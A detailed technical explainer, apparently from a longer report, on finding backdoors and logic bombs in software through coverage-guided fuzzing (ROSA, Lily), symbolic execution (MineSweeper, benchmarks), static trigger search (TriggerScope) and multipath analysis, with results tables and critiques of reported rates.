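*Coverage-guided fuzzing* runs a program on many inputs and uses the code that each run reaches to decide which inputs to vary next. Developers mostly use it to find inputs that crash a program. The ROSA system uses it to find backdoors, which normally don't cause crashes. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) report that ROSA found all 17 backdoors in a test collection, in about an hour and a half on average.

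### The search loop

ROSA is built on AFL++, a widely used open-source fuzzer. AFL++ works in a loop:

1. The tester supplies a few *seeds*, which are sample inputs to start from. For a PDF reader, these would be PDF files.
2. AFL++ picks a seed and *mutates* it, which means making small random changes.
3. It runs the program on the result. *Instrumentation*, extra code that AFL++ inserts when it compiles the program, records which parts of the program run.
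4. If the program crashes, AFL++ saves the input for a person to examine.
5. If the run reached new code, AFL++ adds the input to the seeds. Otherwise it discards the input and returns to step 2.

AFL++ measures coverage in *edges*, the steps from one block of code to the next. It keeps a table with one entry per edge, clears it before each run, and counts how many times the run takes each edge. If the tester has only the compiled program, AFL++ can run it in an emulator and record the edges there, though this is slower.

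Because of step 5, an input that gets past one check becomes the starting point for attempts to get past the next.

### Finding "mirror" one letter at a time

The invented `sync` tool deletes nothing unless its `mode` argument is "mirror", which a random six-letter string has a 1 in 308,915,776 chance of matching. Edge coverage alone does not improve these odds because the comparison is a single branch. Both "mirrox" and "qwerty" fail it in the same way, so coverage doesn't show that "mirrox" is closer.

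AFL++ can deal with this by splitting the comparison into six comparisons of one letter each. A string that starts with "m" now takes a new edge, so AFL++ keeps it and varies it further. Each letter takes 26 random attempts on average, and the whole word takes 6 × 26 = 156.

This assumes the fuzzer always changes the right letter. If it also picks the position at random, each letter takes 156 attempts and the word takes 936, which is still about 330,000 times fewer than guessing the whole string would take. AFL++ has a second technique that can be even faster. It identifies which part of the input ends up in a comparison and inserts the value the program compares it with.

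Kokkonis and colleagues consider these techniques essential for their purpose, because many backdoors wait for a fixed password or keyword.

### Conditions outside the arguments

Once the fuzzer has found "mirror", feedback can guide it only as far as the date check. A fuzzer that varies only the arguments cannot change the date or put copies into the remote storage, however many calls it makes.

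Some fuzzers also vary a program's surroundings. *Finding Bug-Inducing Program Environments* (2023) describes AFLChaos, which mutates the files that a program reads as well as its direct input, and keeps the combinations that reach new code. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* recommends *fault injection*, which simulates problems such as missing files and broken network connections, and *snapshot fuzzing*, which returns the program to a saved state before each test. If a tester took a snapshot of the Deadbugz server after its third tool call, every test would start past the threshold, but the tester would need some reason to take the snapshot there.

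Delayed faults are harder to find by fuzzing. According to GitHub, fuzzers usually allow each run between 1 and 10 milliseconds, because they depend on hundreds or thousands of runs per second. They would therefore mostly miss faults that take even a few seconds to appear, and the delayed write failures in one of the NuGet packages take much longer than that.

### Recognising a backdoor that does not crash

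To find a backdoor, a fuzzer must both run the harmful code and detect that it ran. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with `sudo`, a Unix program that lets a user run a command as another user after entering a password. They added a few lines that make it accept a second, fixed password. Entering this password doesn't cause a crash, and `sudo` runs the command as it would for a legitimate user.

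ROSA's oracle examines *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program needs them to affect anything outside itself. An ordinary wrong password causes `sudo` to make the calls needed to print an error message, while the secret password causes it to make those needed to start a new process, so the secret one stands out among thousands of wrong passwords.

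The general rule is that inputs of the same *family*, meaning inputs the program is supposed to treat alike, should lead to similar system calls. This is a *metamorphic* oracle, which checks a relation between two runs, so nobody has to specify the correct result of either one.

Somebody still has to decide which inputs belong together, and listing the families by hand would be impractical for most programs. ROSA estimates them from coverage, in two phases:

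- **Collecting examples.** AFL++ fuzzes the program for one minute. ROSA stores inputs that took different combinations of edges, as examples of normal behaviour. A backdoor is unlikely to open in such a short time.
- **Looking for exceptions.** AFL++ fuzzes the program again, this time for hours. For each new input, ROSA finds the stored input with the most similar edges and compares the kinds of system call that the two runs made. It reports any difference.

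Suppose a new input takes four edges and makes two kinds of call, `read` and `open`. Stored input A took two of those edges and stored input B took one, so ROSA compares the new input with A. If A made only `open` calls, ROSA reports the extra `read`. Kokkonis and colleagues have since published minor corrections to how ROSA selects the stored inputs.

If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some kinds of normal behaviour and later reports them as suspicious. If it is too long, AFL++ may trigger the backdoor during that phase, and ROSA may record the result as normal. The researchers tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and judged all of them acceptable, although at the worst setting ROSA found the backdoor in only 72% of runs. In a follow-up paper, however, they write that the length needs careful calibration for each program, fuzzer configuration and computing environment.

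ROSA compares the kinds of system call a program makes and ignores the calls' contents. This should be enough to detect a tool that unexpectedly deletes a local file, since Linux has separate calls for deleting files. It might not be enough to detect an unexpected remote deletion by `sync`, because uploads and remote deletions can consist of the same kinds of call.

### Seventeen backdoors and 180 runs

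No ready-made collection of backdoors existed for testing ROSA, and some samples from earlier research had been lost, so the researchers assembled their own collection, called ROSARUM. Seven of its backdoors are authentic. Four come from internet router software, and attackers inserted the other three into the server programs PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd.

The other ten backdoors are synthetic. One is the `sudo` example. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the remaining nine in programs from an established fuzzing benchmark, and ROSA's developers ran the tool on them without knowing how the backdoors worked. In one of these programs, a secret keyword in a database query deletes the user's home directory.

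The team ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, using eight processor cores for up to eight hours per run. A selection of the results shows how much they vary.

| Program with the backdoor | Runs that missed it | Average time to find it | Reports to check by hand (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router | 0 of 10 | 1 min 29 s | 1 |
| vsFTPd | 0 of 10 | 5 min 41 s | 4 |
| `sudo` | 0 of 10 | 8 min 5 s | 1 |
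| SQLite (database) | 0 of 10 | 1 h 3 min | 26 |
| ProFTPD | 4 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 |
| libsndfile (sound library) | 3 of 10 | 5 h 5 min | 12 |
| Belkin router, standard seeds | 10 of 10 | never found | 4 |
| Belkin router, specialised seeds | 3 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 |

The claim that ROSA found all 17 backdoors depends on the last row of the table. With the standard seeds for web servers, AFL++ never triggered the Belkin backdoor in 80 hours of fuzzing. The researchers then supplied simpler seeds aimed at the code that reads web addresses, a convenient place to hide a secret value, and seven of the ten runs found the backdoor. Across all 17 backdoors, counting both sets of Belkin runs, 156 of 180 runs (87%) found the backdoor they were testing for.

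Kokkonis and colleagues give the average time to find a backdoor as 1 hour, 30 minutes and 35 seconds "across all 156 successful runs". But this equals, to the second, the unweighted mean of the 17 averages for individual backdoors, using the specialised seeds for Belkin, so each backdoor counts equally however many of its runs succeeded. ROSA found nine of the 17 in under an hour on average, so a tester might well finish sooner than the overall average, or might need most of a working day.

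All 24 failures came from the search, because AFL++ never produced an input that opened the backdoor in those runs. Whenever AFL++ did produce one, ROSA's oracle recognised it, so the oracle was very reliable on this collection.

All 17 triggers are part of the program's input, such as a password, a command or a value inside an image file. None depends on the date or the number of earlier calls, so the results provide little evidence about triggers like those in the NuGet packages or Deadbugz. The researchers also left out the xz Utils backdoor because of its signature check. ROSA works only on Linux programs for x86 and x64 processors. None of the programs in ROSARUM is an agent tool.

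### Checking the reports by hand

ROSA reports a possible backdoor when two apparently similar inputs lead to different system calls. This can also happen without a backdoor, so an expert has to rerun both inputs, look at the calls that differ, and decide whether the program should be making them. In ProFTPD, the suspicious run switched to the administrator's identity and started a command shell, which an FTP server should not do in response to a request for help.

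Each report took about two minutes to check. An expert who picked reports at random would have to check seven on average, or about a quarter of an hour's worth, for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. Without ROSA's oracle, they would have to sort through all the inputs that AFL++ had saved, which numbered from 167 to more than 12,000 per program.

If the program has no backdoor, every report is a false alarm, and the expert has to check them all. The ten failed Belkin runs would have looked the same to the expert, who would have checked about four reports, correctly dismissed each one, and perhaps concluded that the router had no backdoor.

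The researchers also tried Stringer, an older program that searches compiled code for fixed text that might be part of a trigger. Stringer was nearly 2,000 times faster, but it found only four of the 17 backdoors and left the expert an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Hours of fuzzing and several false alarms per program are too much for developers who want to check every change. The same group built Lily for them, and *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) tests it in ten-minute runs. Lily fuzzes the new version of a program and reports an input only if it triggers a combination of system calls that the old version doesn't make on the same input and that the new version doesn't make on any of a set of inputs saved from earlier fuzzing.

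Each condition removes many of the other's false alarms. In Lily's runs on harmless single changes, the first condition alone raised an alarm 14% of the time, the second alone 10%, and both together 0.2%. For whole releases, which bundle many changes, the rates were 20% and 58% separately and 4.3% together. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two versions of libsndfile, which Lily flagged every time.

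Lily detected planted backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on releases. It also identifies the changed lines involved, on average twelve or fewer per program, even where two releases differed by two million lines. This comparison would suit a case like the counterfeit email package, in which an update added the harmful code. It requires a clean earlier version, so Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using ROSA once to check for existing backdoors.

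The 90% applies to backdoors in code that the fuzzer can reach, not to backdoors in general. Lily can't detect a backdoor in code that the fuzzer does not run, and it detected every planted backdoor at least once, so the fuzzer must have been able to reach all of them. In a separate measurement on 337 ordinary code changes, ten minutes of fuzzing reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. This was mainly because many *harnesses*, the small programs that developers write to feed the fuzzer's inputs to their code, never called the part that had changed.

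### Coverage as a guide

AFL++ treats new coverage as a sign of progress, and there is good evidence that this helps. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. Sessions in which coverage rose were more likely to find bugs. So were sessions in which it fell, presumably because developers had added code that the old inputs did not reach.

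Low coverage is a bad sign. According to GitHub, OSS-Fuzz had tested the media library GStreamer for seven years but covered only about 19% of its code. A GitHub researcher then found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Fuzzers can also miss code in the libraries a program depends on. OSS-Fuzz tested the PDF library Poppler without instrumenting several of its dependencies, so the fuzzer got no feedback from them. ROSA partly avoids this problem because half of its AFL++ instances also instrument external libraries.

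High coverage is much less informative. *Fuzzwise* (2025) reports on a small Java program in which a fuzzer reached 100% coverage within five minutes without finding inputs effective at triggering the program's errors. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that a fuzzer will not reach 100% coverage in most real software, regardless of effort. Shirai, Nourry and Kashiwa (2026) compared programming languages on OSS-Fuzz and found that fuzzing covered more of the changed code in Python projects but took longer to detect their bugs.

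Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *From Coverage to Causes*, tested more directly whether new coverage leads a fuzzer towards dangerous inputs. They took 160 JavaScript programs known to trigger vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and about 3,000 harmless ones. They went through these programs as a fuzzer would, keeping one only if it reached new code. Over ten repetitions, this rule kept an average of about 1,400 harmless programs, nearly half, but only about 22% of the dangerous ones.

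A real fuzzer saves an input that crashes the engine even if it reaches no new code, so fuzzers don't necessarily miss four out of five vulnerabilities. But they can discard the inputs that would lead to a crash. In one of the examples, the fault appears only after a function has called itself many times. The first few calls already cover all the function's code, so the fuzzer doesn't keep a program that makes more calls and can't build on it to reach the fault.

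The loss is greater when the harmful behaviour is silent, because the final input doesn't cause a crash that would make AFL++ save it. Lily examines only the inputs that AFL++ has kept, so if an input deletes a file without reaching new code, Lily may never compare its system calls.

Ganguly and Menzies propose guiding the fuzzer mainly by features that past vulnerabilities had in common, and less by coverage. In a 96-hour trial on a 2023 version of V8, their fuzzer found two crashes, the first after five hours. Of three existing fuzzers, two found one crash each, after 87 and 94 hours, and the third found none. The result is encouraging, but four crashes in total are weak evidence, and they treat the trial only as a check on their main analysis.

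GitHub suggests *value coverage*, which also rewards the fuzzer for trying new ranges of values in selected variables. Its example is a web server function that divides by 2 × 2,156 minus a number supplied by the visitor. The division fails if the number is 4,312, but a fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding a problem. Code coverage does not guide the fuzzer here because every run covers the same line, and splitting comparisons does not help because the code contains none. Value coverage would at least lead the fuzzer towards the right range. A program that calculates inputs from the code, as MineSweeper does for some triggers, could solve the equation directly.

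## MineSweeper: calculating the input that opens a branch

A fuzzer tries values until one passes a check, whereas symbolic execution calculates a suitable value from the check itself. In GitHub's division example, it would treat the visitor's number as *x* and solve 2 × 2,156 − *x* = 0 in one step. MineSweeper, a system published in 2008, applies this method to hidden triggers in malware.

### Solving for the deletion in `sync`

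The hypothetical `sync` tool deletes remote copies only in "mirror" mode, on the first of the month, when copies exist. A symbolic execution engine follows the code using symbols in place of specific values, with *m* for the mode argument, *d* for the day of the month and *r* for the number of remote copies.

At the first `if`, the condition *m* = "mirror" could be true or false, so the engine splits its analysis in two and records a constraint on each side. The "mirror" side splits again at the date check, and once more at the check for copies. This gives four paths:

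| Path condition | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| *m* ≠ "mirror" | uploads only |
| *m* = "mirror" ∧ *d* ≠ 1 | uploads only |
| *m* = "mirror" ∧ *d* = 1 ∧ *r* = 0 | uploads, looks for copies, finds none |
| *m* = "mirror" ∧ *d* = 1 ∧ *r* > 0 | uploads, then deletes the copies |

The engine passes the last condition to a constraint solver, which might return *m* = "mirror", *d* = 1, *r* = 1. The tester sets up those conditions, runs the original tool and records the deletion.

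A solver can also prove that a path is impossible. If the deletion were behind a further check that `mode` equals "copy", the path condition would require *m* to be two different words at once, and the solver would report that the condition has no solution. A fuzzer would never reach the deletion, and the tester wouldn't know whether to keep trying.

Concolic execution reaches the deletion one branch at a time. A first run with "copy" on the 15th fails the first check, so the engine reverses that constraint and solves it to get "mirror". The second run fails the date check, which gives *d* = 1 in the same way, and the third stops because the storage is empty. The fourth run can delete something if the storage contains a copy.

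The solver provides only the value *r* = 1, so the tester has to arrange for that copy to be listed, either by putting a file in the storage or by making the sandbox intercept the call to `remote_copies` and return an invented list. With an invented list, the tool will try to delete a file that does not exist. The trace will show the attempt, but the storage service will probably return an error, and whatever the tool does after a successful deletion will remain untested.

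### Which inputs to treat as unknown

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues describe MineSweeper in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*. Their running example is a program, modelled on an email worm, that attacks a website only if the clock reads 10:06 on 9 November. A tester who set the clock to a random minute of the year would trigger the attack about once in 525,600 attempts.

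An analyst first chooses *trigger types*, the kinds of input on which hidden behaviour might depend. MineSweeper lists several, including the clock, the keyboard and the network. The analyst can add any library function, but must specify where in memory its result appears. If the analyst doesn't know which inputs the behaviour might depend on, MineSweeper can monitor the inputs the program reads and prompt the analyst about each one.

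MineSweeper treats only the marked inputs as unknowns. Every other value stays as it is on the test machine, so a branch that depends on one of those values goes only one way. If an analyst testing `sync` marked the argument and the clock but not the result of `remote_copies`, the storage would always appear empty, and MineSweeper would never explore the branch that performs the deletion.

The same applies to the other triggers in this report. For most of the NuGet packages, the analyst would have to mark as unknown both the clock and the random number that decides whether a query shuts the program down. For the Deadbugz server, the analyst could let the engine follow a sequence of calls or mark the call counter as unknown. Marking the counter is quicker but can produce values that the program would never reach in use. Bailey and Nicholas report this kind of false alarm in systems that analyse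 functions without the context in which the program calls them.

### Mixed execution and replay

Running every instruction symbolically would be slow and produce enormous formulas. MineSweeper therefore runs an instruction symbolically only if it uses a value derived from a marked input, and runs the rest normally. In the experiments, between 0.0004% and 0.005% of instructions needed to run symbolically.

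When the program reaches a branch that depends on a marked input, MineSweeper writes one formula for each outcome and gives both to its solver, STP. There are three possible results:

- **The formula has a solution.** MineSweeper adds the path to its list for further exploration and keeps the solution as a test input.
- **The formula has no solution.** No input can take the program down that path, so MineSweeper drops it.
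- **The solver runs out of time or memory.** MineSweeper abandons the path without knowing whether it is possible.

MineSweeper gives priority to new branches over further iterations of a loop. It restarts the program for each path rather than saving the program's state at a branch and following both outcomes from there.

A component called the Runner then executes the original program with the solutions. It intercepts the calls that the analyst marked and replaces their results, so the program receives 10:06 on 9 November whatever the real time is. It can also return different results for the first and second call of the same function. This could help in testing the NuGet package whose write commands start to fail 30 to 90 minutes after launch. If the package measures the delay by comparing two clock readings, the Runner could make the second two hours later than the first, so the tester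 would not have to wait.

MineSweeper needs only the compiled program. Malware authors often compress or scramble their code to make it hard to read, but the program has to unpack itself to run, and MineSweeper analyses the instructions as they execute.

### Four programs, each in under half an hour

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on two email worms, a commercial program that records keystrokes, and a tool for flooding websites with traffic.

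| Program | What it waits for | Branches that depend on the trigger input | Total time | Time spent in the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | dates in February 2004 | 11 | 28 min | 2.2 min |
| NetSky | 26 February 2004, from 6 to 9 a.m. | 6 | 9 min | 0.3 min |
| Perfect Keylogger | a keyword in a window title | 2 | 2 min | under 0.1 min |
| TFN | commands from the network | 14 | 21 min | 6.5 min |

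In all four cases, MineSweeper suggested the right trigger type and the researchers confirmed it. For MyDoom, it found two attack dates, 1 and 3 February, and the date the worm stops spreading, 12 February. The attack dates matched those the security company Symantec had published.

Analyzing Perfect Keylogger required some human help. The program looks for the keyword with a standard library function that compares text one character at a time, and MineSweeper treated every comparison as a new branch. Progress was very slow until the researchers replaced the function with a *summary*, a short description of its effect. The two minutes in the table are for the analysis with the summary. Summaries are reusable because many programs call the same library functions.

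Samhi and Bartel (2021) report in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* that MineSweeper was tested on four real programs and analysed each in under 30 minutes. They add that a person still has to decide whether a trigger it finds is a logic bomb. These are good results for a prototype, and Brumley and colleagues estimate that the same work could have taken days by hand. But four programs are too few to estimate how often the method succeeds, and none had more than 14 branches that depended on the marked input. Brumley and colleagues could also check their findings against triggers already documented by others, which a tester with an unfamiliar tool cannot do.

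### Why no program can find every trigger

Brumley and colleagues point out that finding all trigger-based behaviour in all programs is *undecidable*, which means no procedure can always give the correct answer. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program eventually finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

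Suppose someone changed `sync` so that it first runs another program P and deletes the remote copies once P finishes. The deletion happens if and only if P halts, so a perfect trigger finder could determine whether P halts by determining whether the deletion can happen. Since P could be any program, a perfect trigger finder would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a finder that is right about every program, but many individual programs are easy to analyse, as the four in the experiment were. Each formula that MineSweeper gives its solver, STP, describes one path of finite length, with variables that can take finitely many values, so in theory STP can always solve it. In practice, STP may run out of memory or take too long, and the number of paths to check may be unlimited.

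Brumley and colleagues use a cryptographic check as an example of a formula that is too hard to solve. They suggest that MineSweeper could continue as though the check had succeeded. The analyst would then learn what the code behind the check does, but not whether any input can reach that code. This approach could get an analysis of the xz Utils backdoor past the signature check.

### A benchmark of 62 small logic bombs

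When a symbolic execution tool fails on a large program, it is often hard to tell why. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) therefore tests tools on very small programs, each written to contain one main difficulty. The "bomb" is a harmless return value that the program gives only if the input solves the problem. A tool passes if it produces an input that triggers the bomb when the researchers run the program again with that input.

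The researchers collected 12 kinds of difficulty from earlier papers and divided them into two groups. In the first, the tool handles values incorrectly. It misses or misinterprets something that affects the branch, so its path condition is wrong and the input it calculates does not open the branch. In the second, the program has so many paths that the tool runs out of time or memory.

They tested three widely used open-source tools. KLEE works from source code, while Angr and Triton work from compiled programs. With a limit of five minutes per case, the results were as follows.

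| Difficulty | Cases | Angr | KLEE | Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about values | 47 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Too many paths | 15 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 62 | 21 | 9 | 3 |

Even the best tool solved only about a third of the cases. Angr solved 16 cases with a one-minute limit and 21 with five minutes, but no tool solved any more when given half an hour, so time was not the main obstacle.

In seven of the reasoning cases, the bomb depends on something other than the program's argument, such as a number that the operating system assigns. The three tools did not treat these values as unknowns and failed all seven cases. MineSweeper's list of trigger types addresses this problem, but it requires input from the analyst.

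Xu and colleagues chose problems already known to be difficult, so their results don't mean that symbolic execution finds only a third of the dormant paths in ordinary software. A comparison with a fixed word or date is among the easiest problems for a solver. The benchmark is better evidence of how tools differ. Angr solved more than twice as many cases as KLEE, but KLEE solved two that Angr did not, so a tester who can run both has some reason to.

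### Path explosion in an image library

Ordinary code in real programs can overwhelm a symbolic execution engine. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with libtiff, a library that reads TIFF image files. In its example, the engine receives a file of 300 unknown bytes, the first two of which must be "II" or "MM". The library compares these two letters one at a time, and the engine creates a separate path for each place where the comparison could fail.

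Splitting a comparison into single letters helps AFL++ but hinders a symbolic execution engine, which can solve for the whole word at once. For a six-letter argument such as "mirror", a single comparison gives the engine two paths, one for a match and one for a mismatch. Splitting the comparison gives it seven, one for a match and one for each letter at which the words might first differ.

Next, libtiff reads how many entries the file's directory contains and goes through them in a loop. The count takes up two bytes, so it could be anything up to 65,535, and the engine may create a new path after each entry to cover the possibility that the loop ends there. But a file of 300 bytes has room for only 23 entries:

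(300 − 8 − 2 − 4) / 12 = 23.8

Here the file's header takes 8 bytes, the count 2, the pointer to the next directory 4, and each entry 12. A programmer who knows the format can see that most of the paths are pointless, but the engine may use up its allotted resources on them before it reaches the code that decodes the image.

Symbolon, built by Zhu and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite such passages into a form the engine can handle, for example by limiting the loop to 23 rounds. The rewritten program may behave differently from the original, so Symbolon uses it only to generate inputs, and measures coverage by running those inputs on the original. In one hour, this raised coverage of libtiff from 1,251 lines to 1,660. Across 32 real programs, KLEE covered 3.69 times as many lines on average with Symbolon as without it. This is a large gain over KLEE alone, but it does not measure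 how much of each program remained unexplored.

### Formulas that are hard to solve

Even a single path can have a formula that is too difficult to solve. *Linear* arithmetic, which adds unknowns or multiplies them by fixed numbers, is usually manageable. *Nonlinear* arithmetic, such as multiplying one unknown by another, is much harder, and Bailey and Nicholas count it among the problems that still limit modern solvers.

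*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) tests a solver-based detector on programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. On 310 programs that use only whole numbers and true-or-false values, half of them with planted logic bombs, the detector found all 155 bombs and raised no false alarms. The median time was 70 milliseconds.

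The detector did less well on a second benchmark, which exists in a linear and a nonlinear version with 150 bombs each.

| Trigger | Found, linear version | Found, nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Particular input | 50 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Fault code | 49 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| All | 149 of 150 | 73 of 150 |

The detector still found every timer but lost about three quarters of the other triggers. A single overall detection rate can therefore be misleading, because it depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic in the test programs.

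Language models may also help with code that a solver can't handle. In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) have a model write helper code for those passages and leave the rest to the solver. Their system, Gordian, runs every resulting input on the original program, so a mistake by the model wastes time but does not produce a false result. They tested it on 53 small logic bombs, a mathematical library and code from four real programs. Gordian improved coverage by 28.5% to 115.2% over the strongest traditional tool.

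### Symbolic execution in practice

Researchers proposed symbolic execution in the 1970s, when solvers were too weak for most programs. Better solvers have since made it practical, but Bailey and Nicholas conclude from their 2025 survey that exploring a program without guidance is often still infeasible. Successful systems limit the analysis to a small part of the program, steer it towards suspicious code, or combine it with another method.

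A common approach is to use a fuzzer for most of the testing and call the solver only when the fuzzer stops making progress. Driller, which works this way, found crashes in 77 of 126 programs from a US government hacking competition, compared with 68 for the fuzzer alone and 16 for symbolic execution alone. The solver added relatively little to the total, but the checks that block a fuzzer for hours are often the kind that hide dormant paths.

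The survey describes BINSEC/SE, which analyses malware by reversing the branch conditions in an initial trace, much as MineSweeper does. It discovered 43 new behaviours in 11 samples. Bailey and Nicholas still list describing triggers automatically as a problem for future research. They would like a system to turn a long path condition into a short, readable statement, such as "runs only if the processor reports this name". For someone who has to approve an agent tool, a statement like "deletes remote copies on the first of the month" would be more useful than the input that caused the deletion.

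Another difficulty the survey describes is that an engine must account for how the program's surroundings respond, including files, networks and devices. This is likely to be a severe problem for agent tools, because many do little except pass requests to a remote service whose code the engine cannot access. A tester has to either write a model of the service's replies or mark them as unknown and accept that the solver may generate some that the service would never send.

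### Looking for triggers without running the code

A tester could also search the code for suspicious conditions without running it. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues did this for Android apps with *TriggerScope*, a 2016 system. They reasoned that a logic bomb's action may look normal, but its condition has to be unusually narrow. For instance, a navigation app is supposed to request routes, so a request for a deliberately long route would not stand out, but a comparison with a fixed future date might.

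TriggerScope uses symbolic execution to work out what each check in the app compares, without running the app. It looks for checks on the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message. It then keeps those that compare the input with a narrow fixed value and control a sensitive operation, such as sending data. The researchers applied it to more than 9,300 apps from Google's app store that used at least one of these inputs. Each step reduced the number of suspicious apps:

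| Step | Apps remaining |
|---|---|
| Contains a check on time, location or text messages | 1,386 |
| The check is suspiciously narrow | 462 |
| The check controls a sensitive operation | 117 |
| Final filters | 35 |

TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in a separate collection, 11 of which a contractor had written for a US defence research exercise. The researchers counted all 35 flagged store apps as false alarms, a rate of 0.38%. This was a strict count, because two of them contained hidden functions, controlled by text message, that resembled backdoors. Most of the others had innocent explanations. For example, one app displayed a welcome message when the phone was at Yamagata Station in Japan.

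Samhi and Bartel could not obtain TriggerScope, so they built their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. They ran it on 508,122 Android apps and finished analyzing 405,810. TSOpen flagged 99,651 of these, about one in four. No antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected malware in 69,822 of the flagged apps, which gives a false-alarm rate of at least 17%.

They also tried to repeat the original experiment. The list of harmless apps no longer existed, so they selected 11,338 new ones by the same criteria. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them, which they report as a false-alarm rate of 27%. But the analysis finished for only 7,297 apps, which makes the rate 42%. The original 0.38% also counts only apps for which the analysis finished, so 42% is the fairer comparison.

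Nearly all the false alarms involved time. Ordinary programs compare times constantly, for example to check whether a trial period has ended. One widely used library keeps trying to open the phone's camera until a time limit expires, and TSOpen classified this as a logic bomb because opening the camera is on its list of sensitive operations.

Samhi and Bartel could bring the rate down to about the original level, but only by greatly limiting what TSOpen checked. One way was to remove more than 11,500 of the 12,755 entries on the list of sensitive operations. TSOpen already missed 46% of malicious apps with the full list, and it would miss between 70% and 95% with the shortened one. Another way was to ignore all code outside the app's own package, but this excludes more than 93% of the code in some apps.

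TSOpen found the same triggers as TriggerScope in the three malicious apps that the original researchers were able to share, but the tools may still differ in ways that the original paper doesn't mention, such as a filter for common libraries. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't prove that the 0.38% rate was wrong, though following the published method is unlikely to produce a rate that low.

A high false-alarm rate is less of a problem if testers use a flagged condition to design a test instead of to judge the app. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest using TriggerScope's output to construct inputs for a run. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, TSOpen's results helped them find any malicious code in less than two minutes on average. At two minutes each, checking all 99,651 flagged apps would take more than 3,300 hours. Someone testing a single agent tool would have far fewer conditions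 to check, and could use each one to choose a date to set or a message to send in the sandbox.

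## The 2007 multipath analyser and JSForce: running both sides of a branch

MineSweeper restarts a program for each path, whereas multipath execution returns to a state saved at the branch. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes an analyser that does this with Windows malware. Like MineSweeper, it calculates a value that would take the program down the other side of the branch. Forced execution, a later method, takes the other side without this calculation. It can reach code for which no solver could find an input, but it can also produce effects that would never occur in use.

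### Saving a program and going back

The 2007 analyser runs the program in an emulator, which imitates a complete computer in software. The analyser labels values that come from outside the program, such as the current time, the contents of a file or data from the network, and tracks each label as the program copies the value or calculates with it. When a branch depends on a labelled value, the analyser saves a *snapshot* of the program's memory and processor state, then lets the program continue. When the program tries to exit, the analyser stops it, restores the latest snapshot, and changes the value so that the branch goes the other way.

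Moser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads a whole number *x* and prints "ok" only if *x* is greater than 0 and less than 2. Suppose *x* is 2.

1. At the first check, the analyser takes a snapshot. The program passes, and the analyser records that *x* > 0.
2. At the second check, the analyser takes another snapshot. The program fails and tries to exit.
3. The analyser returns to the second snapshot and solves for a number greater than 0 and less than 2. It changes *x* to 1, and the program prints "ok".
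4. The analyser returns to the first snapshot, changes *x* to a number that fails the check, such as 0, and lets the program exit.

The results list the printed text together with the condition for it, *x* = 1.

### Keeping related values consistent

The analyser changes every value that carries the same label as the one the branch tests, because changing that one value alone is usually not enough. Suppose a program reads a number, passes a copy to a function that exits unless the copy equals 5,384, and then prints the original. If the number is 0 and the analyser changes only the copy, the program passes the check and prints 0, which no real input could make it do.

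Values that the program has calculated from the input have to change too. In another example, a program converts two typed digits into a number and checks whether it is 82. The analyser records each step of the conversion as an equation, which amounts to

10 × first digit + second digit = 82

A constraint solver finds the digits 8 and 2, and the analyser updates the typed text and all the intermediate results. This works only for linear arithmetic. If a related value has gone through a table lookup or a bitwise operation, for example, the analyser can't update everything consistently and leaves the other side of the branch unexplored.

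Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo what the program has done outside its own memory. A program that had already sent a message would send it again on the next path, and the server might close the connection. The analyser therefore blocks outgoing traffic, reports success to the program, and supplies random characters as replies. It labels these characters so that it can work out which replies would send the program down other branches. Moser and colleagues used this to extract commands that a remotely controlled program accepts and the action each one triggers.

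### What 308 malware samples showed

Moser and colleagues tested the analyser on 308 samples from an antivirus company. Of these, 229 read at least one of the labelled inputs, and 172 used one in a branch, which gave the analyser another side to try. For these 172, the researchers compared how many *basic blocks* (stretches of code without a branch) the analyser reached with how many a single ordinary run reached.

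| Additional code reached | Samples |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 21 |
| 10% to 50% | 71 |
| 50% to 200% | 37 |
| More than 200% | 43 |

The analyser therefore reached at least 10% more code in 151 samples, or 49% of the full set. The largest increase was 3,414%, for a worm that runs its main code only if its file name contains a certain string.

These percentages measure the gain over one run, not the share of the program that the analyser covered. A sample that exits at its first check executes very little code in that run, so any progress past the check produces a large percentage gain. The analyser had only 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out.

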